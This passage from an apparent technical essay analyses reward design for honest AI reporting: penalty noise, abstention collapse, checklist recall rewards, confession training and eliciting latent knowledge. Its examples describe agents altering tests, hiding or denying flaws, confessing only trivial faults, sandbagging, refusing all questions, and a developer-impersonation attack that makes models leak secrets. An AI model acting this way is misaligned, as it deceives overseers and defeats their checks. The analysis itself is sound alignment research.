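Offenders in Becker's model know the odds of being caught before they act, but an agent in training is affected by those odds only through the scores it receives, and rare penalties make those scores very noisy. In the table below, the gain from silence is 2 points and the overseer sets the penalty at one and a half times the minimum, so silence loses 1 point on average in every row. The last column shows how many silent reports it takes for that average loss to match the typical chance variation in the average.

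| Chance of discovery | Minimum penalty | Penalty used | Silent reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5% | 40 | 60 | about 170 |
| 1% | 200 | 300 | about 890 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,000 | about 9,000 |

In Becker's model, all five penalties deter equally well if offenders care only about average outcomes, but the one that requires the least work from auditors takes by far the longest to learn from.

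A common training algorithm, the one He and colleagues modified, makes the problem worse. It compares several attempts at the same task and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose the agent writes eight reports on a release with the flaw, and four omit it. The overseer has a 5% chance of discovering each omission and deducts 100 points for each one it discovers, which is two and a half times the minimum penalty. The total score of the four reports that omit the flaw, after the division, shows which way training pushes the agent.

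| Omissions discovered among the four | How often | Push towards silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | +4.0 |
| One | 17% | −1.4 |
| Two or more | 1% | about −2.3 |

The push averages +3.0, so the agent learns to stay silent even though it loses an average of 3 points by doing so. A larger penalty hardly helps because it also increases the spread, which limits the push from a single discovery to about −1.5.

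Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a related result for penalties on wrong answers. If one of eight attempts gives a wrong answer and the other seven say "I don't know", the wrong answer scores −2.65 after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, whether the penalty was 1 point or 1,000. When answers are this rare, a penalty meant to make the model answer only if it is at least 82% sure trains it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

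The same division can inflate tiny rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was one of the few differences left between them, so the algorithm stretched it to full size. Varying the size of the bonus tenfold made no clear difference, and training collapsed at every setting. (Ng and colleagues' guarantee didn't apply, because this bonus depended on the agent's own predictions.)

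Leaving out the division restores the size of the penalty, but a large penalty can then cause other problems. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. They used a version of the algorithm without the division and varied only the penalty for a wrong answer.

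| Penalty for a wrong answer | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Got under 2% wrong, and declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Got under 1% wrong, but at one point in training declined 97% of easy puzzles |
| 20 | Declined everything |

With a penalty of 10, the model recovered and declined only 10% of easy puzzles by the end of training. Moderate penalties also worked on harder material. On competition maths, a penalty of 1 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and it still answered 87.6% of problems correctly. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems. Merely telling a model about the penalty had very little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for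 a wrong answer, and the models still almost never declined.

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for the collapse into declining every question. If a model answers with probability *a*, the training signal on its decision to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.25 when it answers half the time but only 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no signal to start again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This ought to pull the model back, but its effect contains the same factor and fades just as fast. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero because declining carries no penalty, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

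The explanation applies only if answering everything would lose points on average, and the proofs cover simplified models rather than ordinary language models. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model eventually started answering again, in a single run.

They recommend training the model without the option to decline. The model always answers and states its confidence, much as in Damani and colleagues' method, and the user decides afterwards which answers to ignore. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained this way with their own models, which were trained with the actual penalty, and found that theirs scored better whenever mistakes were penalized. The choice probably depends on whether the overseer worries more about mistakes or omissions. A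 model makes fewer mistakes when it can decline, but it can also hide a likely flaw by saying "I don't know", which it can't do if it must state its confidence.

The simplest remedy for omissions is to make their discovery nearly certain during training. The company can build practice releases from old versions with known flaws, or plant new flaws itself. A penalty of 3 is then enough, and the agent receives it almost every time it hides something.

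### Rewarding coverage and accuracy together

A penalty for omissions pushes an agent to say more, countering the pressure from error penalties to say less. Search engine researchers have long measured this trade-off with *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that a report includes, and *precision*, the share of its statements that are true. A reward needs both, because an agent can get perfect precision by stating one fact it is sure of, and high recall by stating everything that comes to mind.

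The difficulty is knowing which facts the agent could have included. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a project at the Chinese company Baidu, build the list from the model's own answers. They worked with questions that need long factual replies, and prepared each question in four steps:

1. The original model answers the question eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
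2. A second model splits the answers into separate claims.
3. A third model compares each claim with the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become the checklist.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this left about 11 items per question out of some 38 true claims. During training, a grader compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The two rewards are

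recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory).

If an answer gets 6 of 11 items right, contradicts 2 and leaves out 3, its recall is 6/11 = 55% and its precision is 6/8 = 75%. An omission lowers only recall. Neither measure covers claims outside the checklist, so Li and colleagues trained another model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate how likely any claim is to be true. The average of these estimates is the truthfulness reward. The best version weighted recall and precision at one quarter each and truthfulness at one half.

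They then tested what happened without one part or the other. The results below are for two sets of test questions, LongWiki and LongFact.

| Training reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
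| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With only the truthfulness reward, the model made far fewer false claims on LongWiki but also left out nearly half of the true ones it had previously included. With only the checklist reward, its answers included more information but were slightly less accurate. Combining the two rewards improved both measures on both sets, and did the same for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

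Recall in this table is less demanding than recall in the training reward. Nobody has a complete list of what a good answer should contain, so the tests divide the number of supported facts by a fixed target, 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, and cap the result at 1. A model could get a perfect recall score on LongWiki with 32 true but trivial facts. The results therefore show that the model stated more true facts, but not whether it stated the ones a reader most needed.

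A more serious gap for anyone worried about concealment is that the checklist contains only what the original model said in at least one of eight attempts. A fact that the model knows but never mentions won't appear on the list, so the model isn't penalized for leaving it out. The Wikipedia check also removes the model's false beliefs, so the method rewards the model for stating beliefs that are correct.

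An overseer could still adapt the idea to the software release. Eight copies of the agent would review the same version, and the overseer would also question each copy about tests, flaws and data. Engineers would check the claims against the code, and the confirmed claims would become the checklist for later reports on that version. This should work well for facts that the agent mentions on some attempts and forgets on others. Such omissions are probably a large part of the problem. The checklist also avoids extreme penalties. If it has 11 items, one omission lowers recall by about 9 percentage points, so a grader that wrongly marks an item as missing does limited damage. Li and colleagues' own grader got 8 of 81 English test questions wrong.

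Li and colleagues countered padding with a length penalty that began above a length of 850 and rose steadily to 1 point at 2,048. But *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) warns that under the algorithm that divides by the spread of rewards, length penalties often trigger a collapse in which answers suddenly become much shorter and much less accurate. Penalizing irrelevant items is usually safer than penalizing length.

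### A schedule for the software release

The overseer can now set penalties that depend on how serious the fact is and whether the agent knew it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". A model scores best by answering when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 50% if *r* is 0 and 75% if *r* is 0.5. But the reward for "I don't know" is the same whether or not the model tried to find out. For the release, the log shows which checks the agent ran, so the overseer can treat an agent that tried to find out differently from one that didn't.

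| What the agent did | Altered tests | Security flaw | Loss of customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a problem and reported it with evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the required check, found nothing and said so | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not run the check, as the log confirms, and said so | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped the check and wrote "not checked" | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Skipped the check and gave an answer anyway | −3 | −4 | −6 |
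| Found a problem and left it out or denied it | −4 | −8 | −16 |

These deductions are in addition to the accuracy score. If an agent ran the check and is still unsure, it gives a probability, and only the accuracy score applies. An agent that searched properly and missed the flaw loses some accuracy points but isn't treated as if it had hidden something.

Inventing an answer never pays, because the log exposes it every time and the deduction is always larger than the 2 points for a clean-looking report. Skipping the check to avoid finding anything doesn't pay either. Even if the grader treated "not checked" as clean, an agent that skipped the search for the flaw would end up with 2 − 1 = 1 point. An agent that searches gets 2 points in the 90% of releases without the flaw and 0 when it finds and reports one, which is 1.8 on average. (If searching takes the agent a lot of extra work and the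 task reward favours speed, the deduction for skipping has to be larger.)

The last row requires evidence that the agent found the problem. A warning printed by the agent's own scan is fairly strong evidence. The overseer can also question a copy of the session directly, as Xu and colleagues did, and compare the answer with the report. But if those answers lead to penalties, training may teach the agent to claim ignorance in them too.

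Facts that nobody listed need their own rule. The overseer could deduct 9 points if the agent left out an unlisted fact that would have changed the decision, and 1 point for each item in the open field that turns out not to matter. On practice releases where the overseer knows all the facts, the agent does best to mention anything with more than a 10% chance of mattering. Under the 40-point penalty, that threshold is 0.25%. The agent loses no points for mentioning an item that does matter, so this rule doesn't discourage reporting bad news the way a deduction for every item would.

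If the agent gains 2 points by staying silent, the penalty for hiding altered tests deters it only if the overseer discovers more than half of such omissions. The threshold is a quarter for the flaw and an eighth for data loss. Discovery rates can exceed all three thresholds on practice releases with known problems, but audits of real releases that discover only 5% of omissions fall short of all of them. The overseer should therefore train the agent on the practice releases and use the audits to estimate how often the agent hides problems.

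## Rewarding admissions separately from the task

A penalty for an omission works only if someone discovers the omission. An overseer can also reward the agent for admitting it. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI have developed a way to do this called *confessions*. A confession is a second report, written by the model after the task, about how it did the task. The developer rewards the confession only for honesty.

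*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns a further reward for admitting it, whereas people who turn themselves in usually lose what they gained.

### From the task to the confession

During training, each attempt goes through these steps:

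1. The model does the task and gives its answer.
2. A grader scores the answer in the usual way.
3. The developer asks the model for a confession.
4. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and argues, for each one, whether its answer met it. It then lists any uncertainties, ambiguities, safety issues or judgement calls that came up.
5. A grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't change the score for the task.

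Suppose the agent was asked to get the release to pass its tests, and it did so by changing two of them. An honest confession might contain the following.

| Part of the confession | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Objective: make the release pass the original tests | Not met. Two login tests failed, so the agent changed the results they expect. The changed lines follow. |
| Objective: keep customer data safe | Met. A trial update on a copy of the database lost no records. |
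| Uncertainties and conflicts | The instructions didn't say whether the agent could edit tests. |

This confession earns full marks, even though the agent failed at its main task. The agent writes the list of objectives itself, so the overseer doesn't need to prepare one for every task. But the grader has to check the list for gaps, because an agent could otherwise leave out the objective it failed.

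The confession grader doesn't need the right answer to the task. Barak and colleagues see this as a major advantage, because a developer can then ask for confessions in all of a model's training tasks instead of only in specially built traps. They hope this will stop models from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

The grader doesn't see the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the discussion under the post, Barak, Wu and colleagues said that showing it to the grader didn't seem to help much. They also want a method that still works if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

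The developer must also keep the two scores separate during training. A confession of crude cheating may be easier to believe than an uncertain report on an honest attempt, so adding the confession score to the score for the whole attempt would also favour whatever work is easiest to confess to. To avoid this, the developer can use the confession score to adjust only how the model writes its confessions.

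Even then, the model uses the same weights for both jobs, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates them more strictly by putting the honesty training into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The researchers switch the adapter off while the model does its main work, so honesty training can't change how the model does the task.

### Why honesty might pay

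Barak and colleagues imagine a programming task so hard that the model has only a 10% chance of solving it, but a 50% chance of fooling the task grader. If a pass is worth 10 points and the model can fool the grader by altering the tests, honest work earns 1 point on average and altering the tests earns 5, so training favours altering them.

The agent could try to fool the confession grader too, and Barak and colleagues don't claim that this grader is any harder to fool. Suppose it also accepts a false denial half the time. But the agent now has an easy way to be honest. It can point to the lines it changed, and the grader only has to look at them. If the grader accepts such an admission 95% of the time and an accepted confession earns 1 point, the average scores are as follows.

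| After altering the tests, the agent | Task | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it and shows the changed lines | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 |
| Denies it | 5 | 0.50 | 5.50 |

Honesty earns the agent more reward on average whenever the grader accepts an honest admission more often than a false denial. In this example, any acceptance rate above 50% is enough. The size of the confession reward doesn't affect which choice is better, because the agent gets the same task score either way.

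That would change if an admission lowered the task score. In the first example of a reward for looking successful, the agent lost 6 points for mentioning the flaw. If admitting the altered tests lowered the score by as much, the confession reward would have to be more than 6/0.45, or about 13 points, before an honest report earned more than a dishonest one.

The agent would also learn quickly from this reward. After one or two confessions of each kind, the average advantage of honesty is already as large as the typical chance variation. With a penalty that the agent incurs only 5% of the time, reaching that point took about 170 silent reports.

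Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that graders will accept honest admissions. A model that cheated on purpose knows what it did and can supply the evidence. Checking one specific fault is also easier than searching a whole answer for everything that might be wrong. Supplying the evidence and checking the fault should both get easier as the cheating gets more blatant.

The argument doesn't cover faults the model is unaware of. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they were confused about the task than when they had broken the rules on purpose. If the agent misread a security scan and believes the flaw is gone, its confession will repeat the mistake.

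### A grader that could not count

Barak and colleagues tested their argument by training a model with a deliberately weak grader, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting.

In one task, the user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In the published version, which is a translation, the first three sentences are labelled 12, 18 and 12 but have 11, 19 and 20 words. When asked for a confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts, and it also mentioned the labels.

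As training went on, more of the model's rule-breaking answers got past the grader. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, yet the accuracy of confessions about rule-breaking answers rose to nearly 100%.

This is encouraging, because the training that taught the model to mislead the grader in its answers did not teach it to do the same in its confessions. But word counts are an easy case. Even a weak grader can probably confirm that a sentence is too long once the model admits it. The grader would have to understand how the login works to confirm that an altered test no longer protects the login page.

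The post also doesn't report a comparison run with the same task training but no confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. A model that learns to cheat might get better at recognising cheating even without it. In before-and-after tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made confessions more complete in most cases and less complete in one. There is some dispute over what those tests measure.

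### Admitting only the small faults

A commenter under the post asked what would happen if the misconduct was too subtle for the grader to notice, such as an agent weakening a test in a way that only an expert would spot. The commenter imagined a 0.1% chance that the grader notices the tampering on its own, and a 5% chance that it misunderstands an honest explanation and marks the confession as inaccurate.

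The agent could then admit to a slow function and a missing comment, and say nothing about the test. The grader would accept this confession 99.9% of the time. If the agent also admitted to tampering with the test, the grader would accept the confession only 95% of the time, so the agent does better by admitting only the minor faults.

The comparison is the same as before, except that the false denial almost always succeeds. Rewarding complete confessions doesn't help, because a grader that has detected nothing will rate the list of small faults as complete.

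The commenter suggested a large bonus that depends on the severity of the worst fault the AI accurately admits. The table below shows how large the bonus for admitting the tampering must be if an accepted confession earns 1 point and the small faults earn no bonus.

| Chance that the grader understands the admission | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 99 |

The commenter thought this would probably work for faults that the grader has more than a 20% chance of understanding. That should include most blatant cheating. It might not include *sandbagging* (when a model deliberately does worse than it can) on tasks with no clear right answer.

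A large bonus also gives an agent a reason to admit faults that never happened. An agent that did nothing wrong earns 1 point for saying so. With a bonus of 4 points, it would earn 5 for falsely admitting to tampering if the grader believed it. Lying would therefore earn more on average if the grader accepted more than 20% of false admissions.

Some models confess falsely even without a bonus. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models admitted to traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as promoting themselves or inventing citations. For each of four traits, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 1 of 40. A few of these confessions may have been accurate, since ordinary models also invent citations. Still, a grader shouldn't reward an admission without evidence. If a model admits to altering tests, the grader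 can require it to quote the exact lines it changed, then compare them with the original files.

Barak and colleagues replied that they were looking at ways to strengthen the grader, for example by giving it more computing time than the model it grades. They were also adding a heavy penalty for any confession that leaves out tampering or a judgement call.

With the commenter's numbers, the stronger grader looks more promising than the heavier penalty. If the grader detects the tampering only 0.1% of the time, the penalty must be more than 49 points, and the agent would learn very slowly from it because it would rarely be applied. If a better grader detects the tampering 10% of the time, it accepts the trivial confession 90% of the time and the honest one 95% of the time, so the honest confession earns more reward on average even without a penalty.

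The bonus is easier to learn from than the penalty because the agent gets it nearly every time it makes a clear admission. But training can only reinforce admissions that the agent already makes at least occasionally, and the commenter worried that models might never try confessions that no human would have written.

Barak and colleagues also pointed out that a model can report an issue in its confession without being able to resolve it. Suppose an agent increased a test's time limit from 2 seconds to 10 because the server was slow. It may be unable to tell whether this counts as tampering, but it can report the change and let the overseer decide. A penalty for omitting a judgement call is therefore fairer than a penalty for judging it wrongly.

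Another commenter proposed building training tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that the developer already knows about, like the flaws planted in practice releases. The proposal works only if the agent also confesses when it exploits opportunities that nobody planted. Several commenters doubted that it would, because an agent might learn to confess only to what it expects the grader to find.

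### What a fixed form misses

A confession has a rigid structure, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. In the example of the error-recording tool that sends customers' email addresses to an outside company, the agent could mention the leak as a safety issue or list "don't share customer data" as an objective. But if it does neither and the grader doesn't check for leaks, the confession gets full marks.

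Barak and colleagues suggest reading the chain of thought along with confessions, since it has no set format and may contain something unexpected. They regard the two as complementary because developers reward confessions for honesty, whereas the chain of thought contains whatever the model found useful for the task. Confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought.

A model given space to report unresolved problems may not use it. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 artificial logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent had sent a database query and never received the results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer the user and fill in a form in the same reply. One section of the form required it to list anything unresolved or declare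 that nothing was.

In two runs, the model declared that nothing was unresolved in 71 and 70 of the 100 cases. When asked directly whether any data was missing, it said yes for all 110 logs that passed the initial checks, so it could recognise the problem. In the second run, 30 forms mentioned the missing results, but the answer to the user also mentioned them in all 30 cases. In the other 70, both the form and the answer left them out, so the user learned nothing extra from the form.

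Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" had a much larger effect than adding the form. The share of answers that did not mention the missing results fell from 73% to 9%, although most answers still relied on old data and only added a warning.

Rocchia only prompted the model, asked for the form together with the answer and gave no separate reward for honesty, so his experiment doesn't test confession training. He also tested only one model on one kind of problem. But the result is a good reason not to treat an empty form as evidence that nothing is wrong. Rocchia recommends checking such declarations against something observable. In the release example, a simple program can reject the statement that nothing is unresolved if the log shows that a security scan started and never finished.

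Someone in the discussion suggested also asking the agent for a second confession about anything it left out of the first, then a third, and so on. This takes little effort, but each new confession needs a grader that can tell whether it is complete.

Forms also create a security risk. One commenter described a competition in which he got more than 20 models to leak secrets by pretending to be the developer. He told each model to put its reply to the user in one field and any information it was withholding in another, which he claimed the user wouldn't see. A release agent trained to confess might describe an unrepaired flaw to an attacker who copies the overseer's request. Barak and colleagues agreed that developers would have to train models to accept such requests only in the *system message*, which the operator controls rather than the user. They added that a model can usually confess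 that it withheld something, and explain why, without repeating the information.

### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

Governments also want people to report their own misconduct, and many laws are more lenient toward those who do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient the law should be.

Suppose factories can save money by dumping waste, inspectors visit 5% of them, and the fine is $10,000. A factory that dumps waste then pays $500 on average. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging $500, or slightly less, to any factory that reports itself, and not inspecting it. Owners who care only about average costs then have no reason to hide what they did, and dumping is no more attractive than before. If 200 of 1,000 factories dump waste and report it, inspectors visit 5% of the remaining 800, which takes 40 visits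 instead of 50.

A factory that caused a large spill might try to report a small one, much as the agent confesses to trivia. Kaplow and Shavell would prevent this by inspecting factories more often the less they admit to. The chance of an inspection should be (*R* − *r*)/(*S* − *r*), where *r* is what the factory pays for the spill it reported, *R* is what it would pay for the most serious admission, and *S* is the maximum fine.

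| What the factory reports | Payment | Chance of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No spill | $0 | 5% |
| Small spill | $200 | 3.1% |
| Large spill | $500 | 0% |

A factory that reports a large spill as a small one pays $200 immediately and has a 3.1% chance of paying another $9,800. On average it pays $500, the same as if it had told the truth. An overseer could audit an AI agent most often when it confesses nothing, a little less often when it confesses to a trivial fault, and least often when it confesses to altering tests. This helps only if the audits can detect the tampering. The factory scheme also saves inspections because an admission settles the matter, but an agent that admits to altering tests may still have hidden something else.

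Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting is even more valuable when inspectors sometimes make mistakes, because mistakes increase the number of inspections needed to maintain the same deterrence. In their model, everyone who is guilty confesses, so everyone punished for a false report is innocent. If confession training works well, a growing share of an overseer's penalties will similarly fall on honest agents, which is another reason to avoid enormous penalties.

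Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why real offenders often stay silent. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, given the chance of being caught. Some people underestimate that chance or the penalty, or don't realise that they broke a rule. Others know that their own chance of being caught is low. All three reasons have counterparts in AI training. For example, a confused model doesn't detect its own failure, and a model that can predict when nobody will check its work is like an offender who knows that detection is unlikely.

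The comparison doesn't hold for deterrence. The factory that reports itself still pays $500, so it has as much reason as before to avoid dumping waste. An agent that confesses to altering the tests gets no penalty, and training still rewards it for altering them. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal misbehaviour after the fact and don't prevent it.

An overseer could try to copy the law by penalising violations that the agent admits. In the earlier example, altering the tests earned 5 points on average, because it fooled the task grader half the time. The overseer could give 5 points for any alteration that the agent admits. The agent would then lose nothing on average by admitting it, and the confession reward would still favour honesty. But altering the tests would still earn five times as much as honest work. If the overseer offered less than about 4.5 points, the agent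 would do better to deny the alteration.

People can also respond to the threat of a penalty they never receive. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the $10,000 fine persuades every guilty factory to confess, so no factory ever pays it. But a penalty that an AI agent never receives in training has no effect on what it learns.

A developer can still use confessions to make cheating less rewarding without penalizing the agent for them. One commenter suggested treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. If the agent admits that it passed by editing the tests, the developer can leave its score unchanged and lock the test files before the next round of training.

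## Why honesty in training may not carry over to new questions

Accuracy scores, penalties and confession rewards all need a grader who can check at least part of what the agent writes. But an overseer most needs honest answers about things that nobody can check. The usual plan is to reward honesty where a grader can verify it and hope the agent stays honest everywhere else. Training might instead teach the agent which answers the grader accepts.

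This is the problem that Christiano and colleagues called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system operates the vault's sensors and machinery in sequences too complicated for people to follow. For each possible sequence, a model predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest.

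In one sequence, the machinery stops a thief from stealing a diamond. In another, the thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steals the real one. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so both get the top rating. To predict the second video correctly, the model must have worked out that the screen would go up, but the video doesn't reveal the screen.

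More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than a capable system finds ways around them. They propose giving the model a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways.

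Two different kinds of reporter would get perfect scores in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers match whenever a person can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

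Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for any system that gives the answers its grader would accept, whether the grader is a person or a program.

### The same score on 100 releases

Suppose a company trains two agents on 100 old software releases, and the grader knows in every case whether a security flaw remained. Both agents understand the code well enough to know this too. One reports what it believes, and the other reports what the grader would conclude. The company then uses them on 10 new releases that all contain the flaw in a form the grader can't recognise.

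| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 training reviews | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws reported in the 10 new releases | 10 | 0 |
| Score if the same grader marked the 10 new reports | 0 | 10 |

Adding the difficult releases to training would make things worse, because the grader would mark every honest report on them as wrong. If the company leaves them out, the scores don't favor either agent. Studying the 100 scores more closely wouldn't help the company tell the agents apart. The company would need a case where someone knows about a flaw that the grader would miss.

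### When rewarding the truth rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the release, one arrow runs from the flaw to the warning a scan prints. Another runs from the warning to the agent's answer, because the agent reads the scan. The grader's verdict depends on what the grader can see, and the reward depends on the answer and the verdict but not directly on the flaw.

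The agent's beliefs form its own version of this diagram, which may be wrong. Its honest answer is its best guess according to that version.

For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answer is also the true one. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that if an agent acts almost optimally however conditions change, it must have learned almost exactly what causes what. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions about the weather. If it learns that a wind gauge has jammed at zero, it should stop taking a reading of zero to mean calm and estimate the wind from the temperature and rainfall. It can do that well only if it has learned how wind, temperature and rainfall are related.

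As an agent gets closer to this ideal, its beliefs approach the true probabilities. If the available evidence proves that the flaw remains, the true probability is 100%, and at some point the agent's estimate passes 50%, after which its best guess is right. A grader who always knows the truth can therefore reward honest answers by rewarding true ones.

### Mistakes that an agent can predict

Real graders make mistakes, and it matters a lot whether the agent can predict them. Suppose the grader gets 5 of the 100 verdicts wrong.

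| The grader's mistakes | Honest agent's score | Evaluation simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 95 | 95 |
| Five flaws in code that the grader's scanner doesn't read | 95 | 100 |

Random mistakes by the grader lower both agents' scores by the same amount. But if the grader always misses flaws in a certain part of the code, an agent that has learned this pattern gains five points by denying those flaws.

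Friedl and colleagues prove that if a grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every fully capable agent is dishonest. A fully capable agent is one that earns the highest possible reward under any conditions. The reward is for matching the grader's verdict, so where the verdict is predictably false, the highest reward goes to a false answer, which the agent gives despite knowing it is false. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The proof covers only the training conditions where the mistakes occur, so the agent might still be honest elsewhere.

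An agent can also learn a grader's pattern of mistakes when nobody can predict each one. If the grader notices a random 40% of flaws of a certain kind, an agent that is sure of such a flaw earns an average of 0.4 points for reporting it and 0.6 for denying it. So the grader has to be right more often than not about each kind of flaw that the agent can tell apart, not just about most releases.

### A tie that good grading does not break

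Perfect grading in training removes the pressure towards dishonesty, but it doesn't guarantee an honest agent. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers a grader that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. With such a grader, "say what is true" and "say what the grader will conclude" lead to the same answers throughout training. The theorem also assumes that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning it may produce any agent with the best possible training score. Such a method may therefore produce an agent that always says what the grader will conclude, even when the grader is wrong.

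The theorem doesn't show that this is likely, and it would hold even if only one training run in a billion produced a dishonest agent. The same reasoning shows that training may produce an agent that is honest except on Tuesdays, if no training example was set on a Tuesday. Few people would worry about that agent, because real training methods favour some agents over others that do equally well in training. They start from a particular model, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The evaluation simulator is a more serious worry because its rule may also be fairly simple, and because every predictable grading mistake favours it.

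The proofs depend on several other assumptions:

- The agent and the developers think in terms of the same set of facts, which excludes ontology mismatch, and each question clearly refers to one of those facts.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- For the results on capable agents and learnable mistakes, the answer must not change anything else that affects the reward. A report that leads the company to repair the flaw before the grader looks would break this condition.

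No real system is as capable as the theorem on learnable mistakes assumes, so an actual agent might fail to exploit some of its grader's mistakes. Limited capability is a weaker objection to the impossibility theorem, which claims only that a dishonest agent with a perfect training score could exist.

### Paying for honesty and training for it

Economists have found ways to make people reveal what they know. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 does best to bid $100. If they bid $90, they could lose to a rival who bids $95, although they would have been happy to pay $95. If they bid $110, they could beat a rival who bids $105 and pay $5 more than the painting is worth to them. The auction makes honesty the best way for bidders to get what they want, without changing what they want.

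Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK, unlike the auction, requires rewards that leave the agent with a disposition to answer honestly that lasts after the rewards stop. The auctioneer has to hand over a painting every time, but once a company has finished training an agent, the agent usually gets no points for its reports, and the overseer still wants honest answers from it.

Training can give an agent a lasting disposition, which makes it more useful than payment but also less certain. A human reviewer who reports flaws only for a bonus may stop when the bonus ends, while an honest disposition needs no further reward. But a well-designed payment makes honesty the best choice in the case it covers, whereas 100 perfect scores in training are not enough to tell whether the agent has become honest or has learned something else that earns the same scores.

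The company could keep scoring reports and training the agent while it is in use. That would help with flaws that somebody later confirms, but not with the 10 releases whose flaws the grader can't recognise, because nobody would know which reports deserve the reward.

### Planting facts that the observer misses

To get an honest agent reliably, a developer needs something that favours honesty when the scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work in the worst case. In their process, one person proposes a way to train the reporter, and another describes a possible world in which that training would produce a human simulator. The counterexample only has to be possible, so a method that fails this test might still work on the systems that companies build. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

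One proposal is to train the reporter on facts that the usual observer would miss. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then grades the reporter's answers. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that repeats the observer's conclusion loses points. Engineers can do the same by planting flaws in practice releases.

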